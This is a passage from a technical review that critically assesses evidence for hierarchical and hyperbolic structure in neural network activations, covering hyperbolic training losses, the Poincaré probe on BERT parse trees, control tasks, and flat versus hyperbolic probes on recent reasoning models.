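Sinha, Yamada and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed published example in *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings*. They trained image classifiers with HypStructure, an extra loss that builds a tree of classes into the activations. One of their datasets, CIFAR-100, groups 100 fine classes into 20 coarse classes of five. The coarse class "trees", for example, contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. For ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, they took the tree from WordNet.

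During training, the method maps each activation into the Poincaré ball and computes an average position for every node of the tree. A fine class is averaged over its own images, a coarse class over all the images in its fine classes, and the root over all images. The main term of the loss falls as the correlation between hyperbolic distance and tree distance, taken over all pairs of nodes, rises. A smaller term pulls the root's average towards the centre of the ball.

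In the resulting hyperbolic UMAP plots, fine classes with the same parent lie close together. Sinha and colleagues also compare versions of the loss. When it includes the inner nodes and the centring term, the images spread from the centre to the rim, which they consider more representative of the original hierarchy.

This reading of the radius is doubtful. Every point on the map is an image from a fine class, and all fine classes in CIFAR-100 are at depth 2, so an image at the centre of the disk is no more general than one at the rim. A faithful map would put the images at roughly the same radius, with only the averages nearer the middle. The centring term can't directly explain the change either, at least with UMAP's default settings. Subtracting the same vector from every activation leaves the Euclidean distances unchanged, so UMAP would build the same graph.

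In a more informative experiment on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, Sinha and colleagues doubled and then quadrupled the weight of the transport branch in the tree before training, and the transport classes moved farther apart on the map. This shows that hyperbolic UMAP can reflect a difference in tree distances when the activations contain one.

The same experiment is circular, because the researchers chose a tree, trained the network to reproduce it and then found it on the map. The tree's appearance shows that the training and the mapping both worked, and that the network applies the tree to new images. It can't show that a network trained only to recognise the classes would arrange them this way. A network trained on a tree with randomly grouped classes might produce an equally tidy map of a meaningless hierarchy.

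Sinha and colleagues use only flat t-SNE to plot the same network trained without the tree. They don't show a hyperbolic UMAP plot of that network for comparison, so a reader can't tell how much of the pattern on the disk would have appeared without the tree.

### Traces of a hierarchy in the ordinary classifier

Their measurements are more informative about the ordinary network than their pictures are. The table gives the correlation between distances in the activations and distances in the class tree. The flat tree loss is an earlier method that uses Euclidean distances and only the leaves of the tree.

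| Data | No tree loss | Flat tree loss | HypStructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.573 | 0.966 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.534 | 0.779 | 0.766 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.429 | 0.834 | 0.841 |

On the two larger datasets, the flat loss reproduced the tree about as well as the hyperbolic loss, so most of the agreement comes from supplying the tree rather than from the curvature.

The first column suggests that the ordinary network had learned part of the hierarchy by itself, but it's hard to say what score a network without a hierarchy would get. Suppose that all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 are equally far apart. The node for a coarse class is an average of five fine classes, so it is closer to those five than to the others. With Euclidean distances, this alone gives a correlation of 0.84 over all 121 nodes, however the classes are assigned to groups. Over the leaves alone, there would be no correlation.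 A score of 0.534 is therefore good evidence of a hierarchy if it was computed over only the leaves, but no evidence if it was computed over the whole tree.

Sinha and colleagues classified each image by its nearest neighbours among the activations. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network got the fine class right for 75.0 per cent of images and the coarse class right for 84.2 per cent. So when it got the fine class wrong, it still got the coarse class right more than a third of the time. If the mistakes had fallen on the other 99 classes at random, this would have happened about 4 per cent of the time. Related classes evidently lie near one another even without a tree loss, perhaps simply because they look alike, as maples and oaks do. HypStructure raised the share of mistakes that stayed within the right coarse class only to about 40 per cent.

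Another comparison uses PCA. Sinha and colleagues prove that when activations match a balanced tree, their eigenvalues fall into distinct bands, as in the eight-leaf tree. On CIFAR-100, both tree losses produced a sharp drop after about the 20th eigenvalue, which matches the 20 coarse classes. The ordinary network had no such drop, so its coarse groups were probably too weak or too uneven to form a separate band. The test is clear, has a proper baseline, and needs no hyperbolic map.

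Hyperbolic training without the class tree had mixed effects. On CIFAR-10, a hyperbolic version of the usual loss raised the correlation with the tree from 0.573 to 0.745. A network with hyperbolic layers reached only 0.604 on CIFAR-10, and its correlation of 0.528 on CIFAR-100 was about the same as the ordinary network's.

### Rings that follow the training loss

In other published pictures, the hierarchy consists of levels rather than classes. In *More Than a Shortcut*, Bhosale, Frăteanu and colleagues (2025) studied early-exit networks, which can classify an easy input after a few layers and skip the rest. Their larger audio model had exits after layers 1, 3 and 12. They added an entailment loss. The activation at each exit defines a cone that opens away from the centre of hyperbolic space, and the loss penalises the activation at the next exit if it lies outside that cone. Points inside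 the cone are farther from the centre than the activation that defines the cone, so the loss pushes activations at later exits outwards.

Hyperbolic UMAP shows the first exit in the middle of the disk, the second around it and the last nearest the rim. Bhosale and colleagues describe this structure as "imposed by our entailment loss". Each sound contributes one point per exit, so the rings show chains of three ordered stages rather than a tree.

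With this training, accuracy at the first exit rose from 58.3 to 82.2 per cent on one audio task. But the flat baseline lacked both the entailment loss and the curvature, so the gain could have come from either. When Bhosale and colleagues moved step by step from a sound's final activation towards the centre, they passed activations from the earlier exits, while the same steps in the flat network reached the centre almost at once. However, they had scaled the flat activations to length 1, so those activations could not have formed concentric rings.

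Two of their results don't depend on the rings. In the first, they clustered early-exit activations from five broad types of sound, and the clusters largely separated voices, bells and engines. The loss didn't include these categories, so the grouping did emerge in training, but a flat network might well have produced it too.

The other result concerns an audio network before any hyperbolic training. Bhosale and colleagues scored how far its activations depart from a tree, relative to the largest distance in the data, where a perfect tree scores 0. The scores were 0.23 to 0.30 within a layer and 0.14 to 0.25 between layers. The researchers conclude that the network is naturally hierarchical across its depth, but they give no score for data without a hierarchy. The low scores between layers could also occur because the activations of two layers form two distant clusters, which increases the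 largest distance and lowers the relative score even if neither cluster contains a tree.

In *H2EM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) drew a similar picture with HoroPCA instead of UMAP. Their model recognises combinations such as "sliced apple" in images. They built a taxonomy with general categories such as "fruit" at the top, single words such as "apple" and "sliced" below them, and combinations at the bottom. Their loss also applies cones to each parent and child in the taxonomy. On the map of 200 text embeddings, the three levels form concentric rings, which Li and colleagues attribute to the loss.

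They also warn that simply mapping activations into hyperbolic space can invert the hierarchy and put "sliced apple" closer to the centre than "fruit". If so, the radius doesn't reliably indicate generality until the model is trained to make it do so. Too much weight on the taxonomy also made the model worse at its task. On one dataset, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered the main accuracy score from 41.3 to 37.0.

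### Language models trained without a hierarchy

These pictures don't show whether a hyperbolic map would reveal a hierarchy in a network not trained to have one. There appears to be no published map of this kind for the activations of an ordinary language model. Guo and colleagues trained a hyperbolic network on MNIST without a tree loss and drew it with CO-SNE, but this doesn't answer the question because digits have no known tree to compare with the map.

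The closest studies keep an ordinary language model fixed and train a small network to map its activations into the Poincaré ball. *HyperGuide* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for partial solutions to mathematical problems. These partial solutions form a tree because each can be continued in different ways. The problem is the root, and depth is the number of reasoning steps. *HyperGuide* trains the small network to place deeper partial solutions farther from the root and to keep those that are close in the tree close together.

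They tested the result on new problems and compared it with a flat version trained on the same objectives. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in the right order; random guessing would give 50%.

| Comparison | Hyperbolic | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two states is deeper | 94.5 | 87.3 |
| Which of two states is nearer in the tree to a third | 88.7 | 78.2 |
| The same, for states on different branches | 82.1 | 69.8 |

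This is better evidence about the activations than a map of the training data would be, because the method had not seen these problems. The activations must contain information about depth and branching, but the supervision determined which information the method extracted and where it went in the ball. Depth is also easy to confuse with the length of the text so far, and states on the same branch share much of their wording. Liu and colleagues plot radius against depth and distance in the ball against distance in the tree, rather than showing a map of the states. The flat version's lower scores suggest that curvature helped fit the tree, although the comparison comes from a single training run.

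Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, show real activations in a hyperbolic disk. They trained a similar network to order the activations by entropy, which is high when the language model is unsure of its next token. The picture shows 3,000 activations from problems held out of training, reduced from 128 dimensions. One version measures closeness to an ideal point on the rim, using the same Busemann coordinate as HoroPCA. Each activation keeps its exact radius and its angle to the ideal point, so its Busemann coordinate is also exact. The picture drops all other directions, which leaves half a disk.

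The activations occupy a broad band, with 90 per cent of them at Euclidean radii between 0.39 and 0.82. In this version, confident and hesitant activations differ more in angle than in radius, and the two groups overlap. The picture therefore shows a rough ordering by confidence, which the training was meant to produce, but no branches. This ordering didn't require curvature, since a flat version ordered 89.5 per cent of pairs correctly on new problems from one dataset, compared with 88.0 per cent for the hyperbolic version. The hyperbolic version was more useful for steering the language model's answers, but that doesn't show that the model's activations form a tree.

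Flat maps of ordinary language models are easier to find, and they show that a hyperbolic map would also need to be checked across repeated runs. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) runs UMAP six times on the activations of a LLaMa model. In one run, a few distant outliers squeezed nearly all the other points into a small area. The outliers the authors examined were punctuation and formatting tokens. Hyperbolic UMAP has the same random elements, so a branch that appears in only one run deserves little trust.

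### Displaying levels without curved space

Researchers also map the features of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions are called features, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) draws them with flat UMAP, treating each feature's direction as a point in the space of activations. No hyperbolic version of such a map seems to exist either. Making one would only require changing the software's setting for the map distance, and the flat map would provide a baseline.

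In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) deal with crowding by using several flat maps instead of a curved one. Their tool, Concept Explorer, starts with an overview and lets the user open a region to see more of its features. They applied it to 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small language model. For each feature, they collected the 16 passages that activated it most strongly and asked another language model to describe what the passages had in common. They then turned the descriptions into vectors and mapped those vectors.

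The tool creates the levels by building a neighbour graph and taking random walks on it. The points that the walks visit most often become landmarks, and the next level up contains only the landmarks. Two landmarks count as similar if the walks link them to many of the same points. UMAP then draws each level separately. In one example, a landmark for special symbols expanded into 20 features, with programming tokens, placeholder markers and list separators in different places.

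This nesting is useful for browsing, but it isn't a hierarchy of concepts. A landmark is an ordinary feature with a well-connected position in the graph, and it need not be more general than the features below it. The user chooses how many levels to build and how many landmarks each contains, so the tool would produce levels from any set of points. The map also reflects the language model only indirectly, because it compares the features' descriptions rather than their directions. Two features with similar descriptions can sit side by side even if their directions are far apart.

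## The Poincaré probe and the syntax of BERT

A picture of a trained network is hard to check because usually nobody knows which tree it should show. Parse trees are an exception, because linguists have annotated large collections of sentences by hand, and researchers can fit a probe to some of the sentences and score it on others. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Boli Chen, Yao Fu and colleagues, 2021) used such trees for the first direct test of whether a hyperbolic probe recovers more of a hierarchy than a Euclidean probe does from the activations of an ordinary network. BERT is now an old and small language model, but the questions the paper raises apply to any hyperbolic probe.

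### How the Poincaré probe works

The probe leaves BERT unchanged and learns two matrices. The first, P, reduces an activation h to 64 numbers. The exponential map, with c = 1, places the result in the Poincaré ball, and the second matrix, Q, moves it within the ball:

q = Q ⊗ exp₀(Ph).

The symbol ⊗ stands for Möbius multiplication, the hyperbolic counterpart of multiplying a vector by a matrix. This operation undoes the exponential map, multiplies by Q and applies the map again, so q equals exp₀(QPh). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Q is redundant in theory but say they kept it for numerical stability. The Poincaré probe therefore amounts to applying a single matrix, as Hewitt and Manning's flat probe does, and then a fixed nonlinear function.

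For a sentence of n words, the distance probe minimizes

(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ | d_T(i, j) − d(qᵢ, qⱼ)² |,

where d_T is tree distance and d is hyperbolic distance. A separate depth probe minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ | depth(i) − d(qᵢ, 0)² |.

These are the flat probe's objectives, squares included, with hyperbolic distance in place of Euclidean distance.

The exponential map changes distances more for long vectors than for short ones. Suppose the matrices turn two words into vectors at right angles to each other. If both vectors have length 0.25, the squared hyperbolic distance between the words is 0.52, compared with 0.50 for a flat probe on the same scale. If both have length 1, the squared distance is 11.2 instead of 8. The Poincaré probe therefore adds distance between words that lie far from the centre in different directions, which is where words deep in different branches should lie.

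### Scores on parse trees

Chen and colleagues trained and tested the probe on the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed English text. Their main measure is the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of the true tree's edges that the probe recovers, ignoring their direction and grammatical type. They also report the rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances.

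| Activations | UUAS, flat | UUAS, Poincaré | Correlation, flat | Correlation, Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo0 (words without context) | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Word order only | 48.9 | 45.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

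Layer 0 of ELMo, another language model from 2018, represents each word by its spelling alone, so it contains no information about the rest of the sentence. On BERT-base, the Poincaré probe missed about a fifth fewer edges than the flat probe. The Poincaré probe had no such advantage on the two inputs without syntax, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it detects syntax without adding any.

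Both probes recovered syntax best from BERT's middle layers, and neither improved with more than about 64 dimensions. The Poincaré probe did better on long sentences and recovered more of the grammatical relations that tend to join distant words. Chen and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to deep syntax, although long sentences don't always have deep syntax trees.

The Poincaré probe scored highest with a curvature near −1, and its score approached the flat probe's as the curvature went to 0. This is the study's best evidence that the geometry matters, because the probe with curvature near 0 is close to a matched Euclidean baseline. The matrices can't cancel a change in curvature by rescaling the points, since the loss always requires neighbouring words to be 1 apart. However, the exponential map also becomes linear as the curvature goes to 0, so the experiment doesn't show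 whether the probe needs hyperbolic space or just some suitable nonlinear function.

### The depth probe is a flat probe

The depth scores provide an unintended check on the comparison. Since the exponential map puts a vector at a hyperbolic radius of twice its length, the Poincaré probe's predicted depth is

d(q, 0)² = 4‖QPh‖².

This is the flat probe's formula, ‖Bh‖², with B = 2QP. The curvature no longer appears in it, and with the same number of dimensions the two depth probes can make exactly the same predictions.

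Yet the reported scores differ. On BERT-base, the flat probe identified the root of the sentence 88.0 per cent of the time and the Poincaré probe 91.3 per cent. On layer 16 of BERT-large, the figures were 90.1 and 91.7 per cent. Curvature can't account for these gaps, so they must come from the number of dimensions, the details of training or chance.

At least two of the flat scores in the table, 48.9 for word order and 82.5 for BERT-large, are identical to those Hewitt and Manning published, so Chen and colleagues may have copied the flat results instead of training the flat probes again with their own settings. If so, part of the gain in UUAS could have the same source as the gain in root accuracy. The curvature experiment suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because the score fell to the flat level when only the curvature changed.

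The published table in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* has only one number for each setting, so random variation between training runs is hard to judge. The documentation for the paper's code recommends training several times and looking at the mean and variance.

### Pictures and sentiment

For their pictures, Chen and colleagues trained one probe on both distance and depth, then reduced its output to two dimensions with ordinary PCA. The squared loss puts words at depths 1, 4 and 9 at hyperbolic radii of 1, 2 and 3, which are Euclidean radii of 0.46, 0.76 and 0.91 in the ball. The levels are therefore well separated and away from the rim, unlike the points in many hyperbolic t-SNE maps.

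In the picture of "it was a pretty wild day", the root word *day* is at the centre and the other words surround it according to their depth. This shows that BERT's activations contain the depths, since the picture made from ELMo0 has no meaningful tree. It doesn't indicate hyperbolic geometry in BERT, because the loss requires this arrangement. The visual comparison with flat space is less fair because, in the additional examples, the flat probe has 768 dimensions and the Poincaré probe has 64, so PCA discards many more dimensions from the flat one.

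Chen and colleagues also trained a probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It has one anchor point for each class and sums the distances from every word in a sentence to each anchor. With BERT-base, the Poincaré version reached 84.9 per cent accuracy on layer 9 and 84.2 on layer 10, compared with 81.7 and 83.5 for the flat version. The test set has only 1,067 sentences, so the gap on layer 10 is about seven sentences.

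When Chen and colleagues fixed the anchors on opposite sides of the origin instead of learning them, the flat probe lost 3.3 points on layer 9 and 4.4 on layer 10, while the Poincaré probe lost 0.7 and gained 0.3. They see this as a strong indication that BERT encodes sentiment in a special geometric way. But their fixed anchors are 4 units apart in the hyperbolic version and 2 in the flat one, so the two versions differ in more than curvature. The sentiment task also has no tree comparable to a parse tree, only two opposite poles. If the Poincaré probe really is better at this task, its advantage may not be specific to hierarchies.

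### Squared distances don't need hyperbolic space

Chen and colleagues suggest that flat probes may underestimate how much syntax BERT encodes, because flat space is poorly suited to trees. But they say they cannot conclude that BERT's syntax is hyperbolic.

This explanation works for plain distances, but both probes use squared distances, and squared distances in flat space can match tree distances exactly. Coenen and colleagues' construction can embed the parse tree of any sentence of up to 65 words in 64 dimensions. The flat probe is harder to fit because a single matrix has to work for every sentence, a problem that the theorems about embedding trees do not cover.

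Squaring also removes most of the extra room in the hyperbolic plane. In the earlier example, each of the 1,536 nodes at depth 10 had about 45 units of the circle. The squared loss puts these nodes at radius √10, or 3.16, instead of 10. The circle at that radius is only 74 units long, which leaves about 0.05 units for each node, although siblings should be 1.41 apart. The Poincaré probe avoids this problem by using 64 dimensions rather than two.

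Later in 2021, Auyespek, Mach and Assylbekov's *Hyperbolic Embedding for Finding Syntax in BERT* tested hyperbolic probes that fit plain distances, as the theorems assume, on BERT and a different collection of English parse trees. In few dimensions, the hyperbolic probes did better than the flat one, which still used squared distances. Above 16 dimensions, the results became increasingly similar. The flat probe's best UUAS was 79.2, compared with 78.8 for the exponential map, and its best correlation with tree distance was 0.81, compared with 0.84.

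The results of Auyespek and colleagues support the claim that a hyperbolic probe needs fewer dimensions than a flat one and ranks longer distances more accurately. This is narrower than their conclusion that hyperbolic space fits trees better than flat space does. The results don't suggest that a flat probe with enough dimensions misses edges that a hyperbolic one can find.

They also tried two other ways of mapping vectors into the ball. The exponential map sends a vector of length 10 to hyperbolic radius 20, while the alternatives send it to about 6 and 3. The three methods' best UUAS scores were within about 0.3 points of each other, so the exact form of the map seems to matter little once the matrix can adapt to it.

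### A nonlinear probe without hyperbolic space

If the exponential map helps because it is nonlinear, other nonlinear functions might help too. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tried several with the same number of parameters as the flat probe. The most successful was the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which replaces the flat squared distance D² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² with

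2 − 2 exp(−D² / 2σ²).

For short distances this is roughly proportional to D², but it never exceeds 2. On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the RBF probe had a higher UUAS than the flat probe in all six languages tested. In English the score rose from 58.0 to 62.8, a gain similar to the Poincaré probe's. A polynomial kernel helped only in English and Tamil, and a sigmoid kernel made the results worse in every language.

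The RBF formula doesn't support White and colleagues' inference that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly. The RBF distance increases whenever D increases, so it never changes which of two distances is larger. Since the recovered tree depends only on that order, a flat probe with the same matrix B would produce exactly the same tree. The kernel must have helped by leading training to a better matrix, which a flat probe could also have used.

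White and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the RBF kernel's insensitivity to long distances. Training therefore concentrates on pairs of words that are close together, and these determine the edges. The correlation with tree distance, which depends on all pairs, improved over the flat probe in only three of the six languages and fell in English.

In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues had already shown how much the training objective matters. They kept the flat probe's distance formula but trained the probe with a standard parsing loss. This loss compares the total length of the correct tree with that of the shortest tree the probe can find, and doesn't require individual distances to be right. UUAS rose in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, while the correlation fell in all nine.

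Changing the loss in flat space can raise UUAS by more than four points, so a gain of four points is not by itself evidence of a different geometry. Unlike the probes in these examples, the Poincaré probe improved both UUAS and the correlation, so it didn't simply gain accuracy on short distances by losing it on long ones. Hyperbolic distance depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as the Euclidean distance between them, so the Poincaré probe can produce trees that a flat probe with the same matrix can't.

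Pal and Pawar's *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) offers a more relevant comparison with a nonlinear probe in flat space. They couldn't reproduce the nonlinear probes of White and colleagues from the published description, so they designed their own, which transforms each word separately before measuring distances. On the last layer of BERT, their RBF variant scored 69.7 and the linear probe 66.7, but on BERT-large the scores were closer, at 60.8 and 60.1. Nobody seems to have compared such a probe with the Poincaré probe on the same layers and trees.

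### Probe or parser?

A probe is supposed to read out structure that the activations already contain, while a parser works out the structure itself. Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue that, apart from limits on complexity, there is no principled difference in how researchers should design the two. Chen and colleagues accept a version of the distinction and judge a probe by its sensitivity, meaning it should score high on activations that contain syntax and low on those that don't.

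To show what a parser would look like, they added a gated recurrent unit (GRU) before the final step. This is a small network that reads the words in order and carries information from one to the next. The table gives UUAS for probes trained on distance and depth together.

| Activations | Flat | Poincaré | Flat with GRU | Poincaré with GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo0 | 20.1 | 19.3 | 68.4 | 74.1 |
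| Word order only | 43.4 | 45.1 | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 69.8 | 73.3 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 73.8 | 78.2 | 79.3 | 86.8 |

With a GRU, the Poincaré probe scored 5.7 points higher than the Euclidean one on ELMo0, which represents each word without its context. The GRU had to learn the relations between words itself, so this advantage can't reflect a hyperbolic structure in the activations. The hyperbolic output evidently helped the combined network fit parse trees, and it may do the same for BERT.

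This also changes how to interpret the low ELMo0 scores without a GRU. A matrix applied to one word at a time gets almost no information about sentence structure, whatever space it maps the word into, so equal scores on ELMo0 don't rule out that the Poincaré probe is better at building a tree from partial information. Joint training produced a small exception even among the simple probes, where the Poincaré version did better than the flat one on word order alone.

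The GRU results are not entirely consistent, however. The flat version was slightly ahead on ELMo's first layer. It also did much worse on BERT than on ELMo, although BERT scored higher without a GRU. One of the flat runs may have trained badly, so the exact size of the gap on ELMo0 may be unreliable.

### Control tasks

Researchers can test a probe's own contribution more directly by training it on a meaningless task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) creates a control for part-of-speech tagging by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which the word keeps in every sentence. A probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

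On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 on random ones, which gives a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. It was only slightly more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorizing the random ones.

For dependency edges, the control randomly assigns each word a fixed rule, so that it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with a hidden layer beat a simpler bilinear probe by 3.3 points on real edges, but it scored higher on the random rule (93.0 per cent) than on real syntax (92.3 per cent). A gain about as large as the Poincaré probe's can therefore come with a much greater ability to fit arbitrary patterns.

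Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) dispute that this is a problem. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, they define probing as estimating the mutual information between activations and a linguistic property, that is, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. They therefore argue that researchers should use the best probe they can find, and that asking whether it extracts structure or learns the task is a "false dichotomy".

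They also object to the random labels. A lookup table that stores each word's label, and guesses the most common one for new words, is the ideal solution to a control task. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorization is part of knowing a language.

Their argument raises a problem for probing in general. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle reconstruct a sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. The remaining question is how easy that information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues note that ease of extraction had no rigorous definition.

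The claim about BERT's geometry is part of that remaining question. The exponential map is reversible, so a vector contains the same information before and after it. If the Poincaré probe's higher score is genuine, it shows that tree distances are easier to read with one particular nonlinear function than with none, but not that BERT itself uses hyperbolic distances.

Chen and colleagues didn't run a control task. White and colleagues point out that the standard ones work on individual words, not on the tree of a whole sentence, so they don't fit this problem. A suitable version might arrange the vocabulary in one random tree and train both probes to predict the distances between words in it. If the Poincaré probe also did better on the random tree, its advantage on syntax would be weak evidence about BERT.

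The study also omitted a randomly initialized network, a baseline on which Hewitt and Manning's flat probe had scored far higher than on ELMo0. Such a network mixes information between words but hasn't learned any syntax, so it gives a probe more information to use. Testing the Poincaré probe on it would have been a stricter test than either baseline in the table.

We also don't know whether the additional edges reflect syntax or meaning. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) replaced many words in the test sentences with invented ones with suitable endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The grammar stayed the same, but flat probes did worse on all three models. With the parser's loss, UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average. With the original loss, BERT's lead over a simple baseline shrank by about half. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the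 probes rely partly on clues from word meaning, although the invented words may also have confused the models. A Poincaré probe could gain its four points by making better use of the same clues.

### Later models

*Fully Hyperbolic Neural Networks* (2021) soon reused the Poincaré probe on networks trained to translate between English and German. The probe recovered 36 per cent of edges from an ordinary network, 50 per cent from a partly hyperbolic one and 59 per cent from one that works in hyperbolic space throughout. The paper concludes that networks learn more sentence structure as they become more hyperbolic.

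All three scores come from the hyperbolic probe, which the paper presents as a fair comparison. Using a flat probe as well would be fairer, since a hyperbolic probe may suit the activations of a hyperbolic network better. The two hyperbolic networks translated better than the ordinary one of the same size, so they may have learned more about sentences, but the probe scores alone don't establish that.

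No one appears to have published a repetition of the original syntax experiment on a recent large language model. Researchers who study syntax in such models have mostly kept the flat probe. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends it to recover the type and direction of each edge. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) still use a linear map to 64 dimensions and squared Euclidean distance.

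The weakness that the Poincaré probe was meant to address persists. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested the flat probe and its polar extension on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Both probes tended to link nearby words and did worse on distant words and on edges deep in the tree. At depth 10 they were no better than distances between the raw activations. In simple sentences with adverbs inserted between subject and verb, a separation of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb edge by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

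Chen and colleagues reported the largest benefits from hyperbolic space in these cases, but Diego-Simón and colleagues did not test a hyperbolic probe. Their controlled sentences vary depth and distance separately, so testing a Poincaré probe on them would show which of the two it handles better. Researchers have since applied hyperbolic probes to other kinds of hierarchy, such as the steps of logical arguments in *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*.

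## Linear and hyperbolic probes on recent language models

Recent studies of language models have moved from parse trees to hierarchies in the task itself, such as a route through a tree or the steps of a mathematical solution. Besides reading a quantity such as depth from the activations, a probe can help to display it or guide changes to the activations that alter the model's answers. Curvature may help with one of these uses and not another. For example, a hyperbolic probe may be better for steering a model even if a Euclidean probe reads the same activations just as well.

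### Reading a tree with flat probes

Dawes and colleagues used only flat methods. Their main models were three versions of Qwen, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Each prompt contained a drawing of a binary tree with three or seven randomly numbered nodes. The model had to give the shortest path between two nodes, or a route through three nodes in a given order. The largest model got 88.5 per cent of the answers exactly right.

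They used PCA to reduce the activations to ten dimensions, then trained a matrix B with two to five rows so that the plain distance ‖B(x − y)‖ between two activations would match the tree distance between their nodes. They fitted a single direction for depth. As a control, they scored the same probes after shuffling the nodes of the tree. In the largest model, both probes did better with the real tree than with the shuffled one, especially in layers 25 to 35. Training on five separate parts of the data gave similar directions.

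A hyperbolic probe could in theory do better, since this probe fits plain distances rather than squared ones, but there is little to gain with such small trees. Seven points in three-dimensional Euclidean space can reproduce the distances of the seven-node tree with a mean squared error of about 0.02, whereas the distance probe's best error on the largest model was 0.40. Most of that error must have another source, such as the dimensions that PCA removed. Dawes and colleagues mention that hyperbolic probes typically need at least 6,000 training steps, compared with 1,500 for their Euclidean ones, but they report no hyperbolic scores.

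The depth probe was not strong even on new trees of the original size, where its best correlation with true depth for the largest model was 0.37. It transferred only weakly to deeper trees, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3 for correct answers on trees of depth 3 and 4.

The distance probe transferred well, but the format of the answers may explain why. Half of the examples asked for a single shortest path, on which any two nodes are as many places apart in the answer as they are edges apart in the tree. The two distances differ only when a route through three nodes doubles back. A probe that read only a node's position in the answer would therefore do well on most distances, in both deep and shallow trees, but not on depth. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling the nodes also breaks the link between tree distance and position. Scoring the probe only on pairs of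 nodes from opposite sides of a reversal would be a better test.

### Do the models use these directions?

Dawes and colleagues also ablated the probes' directions, removing them from the activations at one layer and having the model answer again. In the tree task, they removed six directions, five for distance and one for depth. This lowered the largest model's accuracy about as much as removing the six leading principal components of its activations during reasoning. These directions evidently matter for the task, whether they represent the tree or the position in the answer.

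They repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They used another language model to label which earlier steps each solution step depended on. Since a step can depend on several others, the result is a graph rather than a tree. The best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth in the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and 0.26 and 0.52 in an ordinary chat model of the same size.

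The table shows how many problems each model had answered correctly but got wrong after the researchers removed different directions. These counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Directions removed | Reasoning model (364 correct) | Chat model (305 correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 (2.7%) | 19 (6.2%) |
| Depth | 11 (3.0%) | 56 (18.4%) |
| Distance | 20 (5.5%) | 103 (33.8%) |
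| Depth and distance | 16 (4.4%) | 119 (39.0%) |

The only evidence for the reasoning model is that it lost ten more correct answers than it did with random directions removed. Removing both sets of directions also did less damage than removing the distance directions alone, so differences of a few problems are probably noise. The chat model's results are much clearer. Dawes and colleagues warn that this model is more fragile in general, but the comparison with random removal partly accounts for that.

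Results on HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical tasks, were mixed. When the model had to find the common ancestor of two nodes, removing the probe's directions made 16 of its 33 correct answers wrong and corrected 16 of its 49 wrong ones, so accuracy did not change. Removing random directions made nine correct answers wrong and corrected 11 wrong ones.

PCA and linear probes found directions that carry information about task structure, and at least the chat model seems to depend on them. The experiments don't fully separate hierarchy from simpler things that vary with it, such as how far an answer has progressed. A hyperbolic probe trained on the same labels would have the same problem.

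### Where flat probes did worse

*Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a 2026 workshop paper by Arnav Raj, compares flat and hyperbolic probes directly, and its results appear to strongly favour the hyperbolic probes. Raj trained both kinds, each with five dimensions, on two models with 7 billion parameters: the R1-trained Qwen model that Dawes and colleagues also used, and an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes had to predict differences in depth, using data from 1,000 logic problems, each solved by a chain of one to five deductions.

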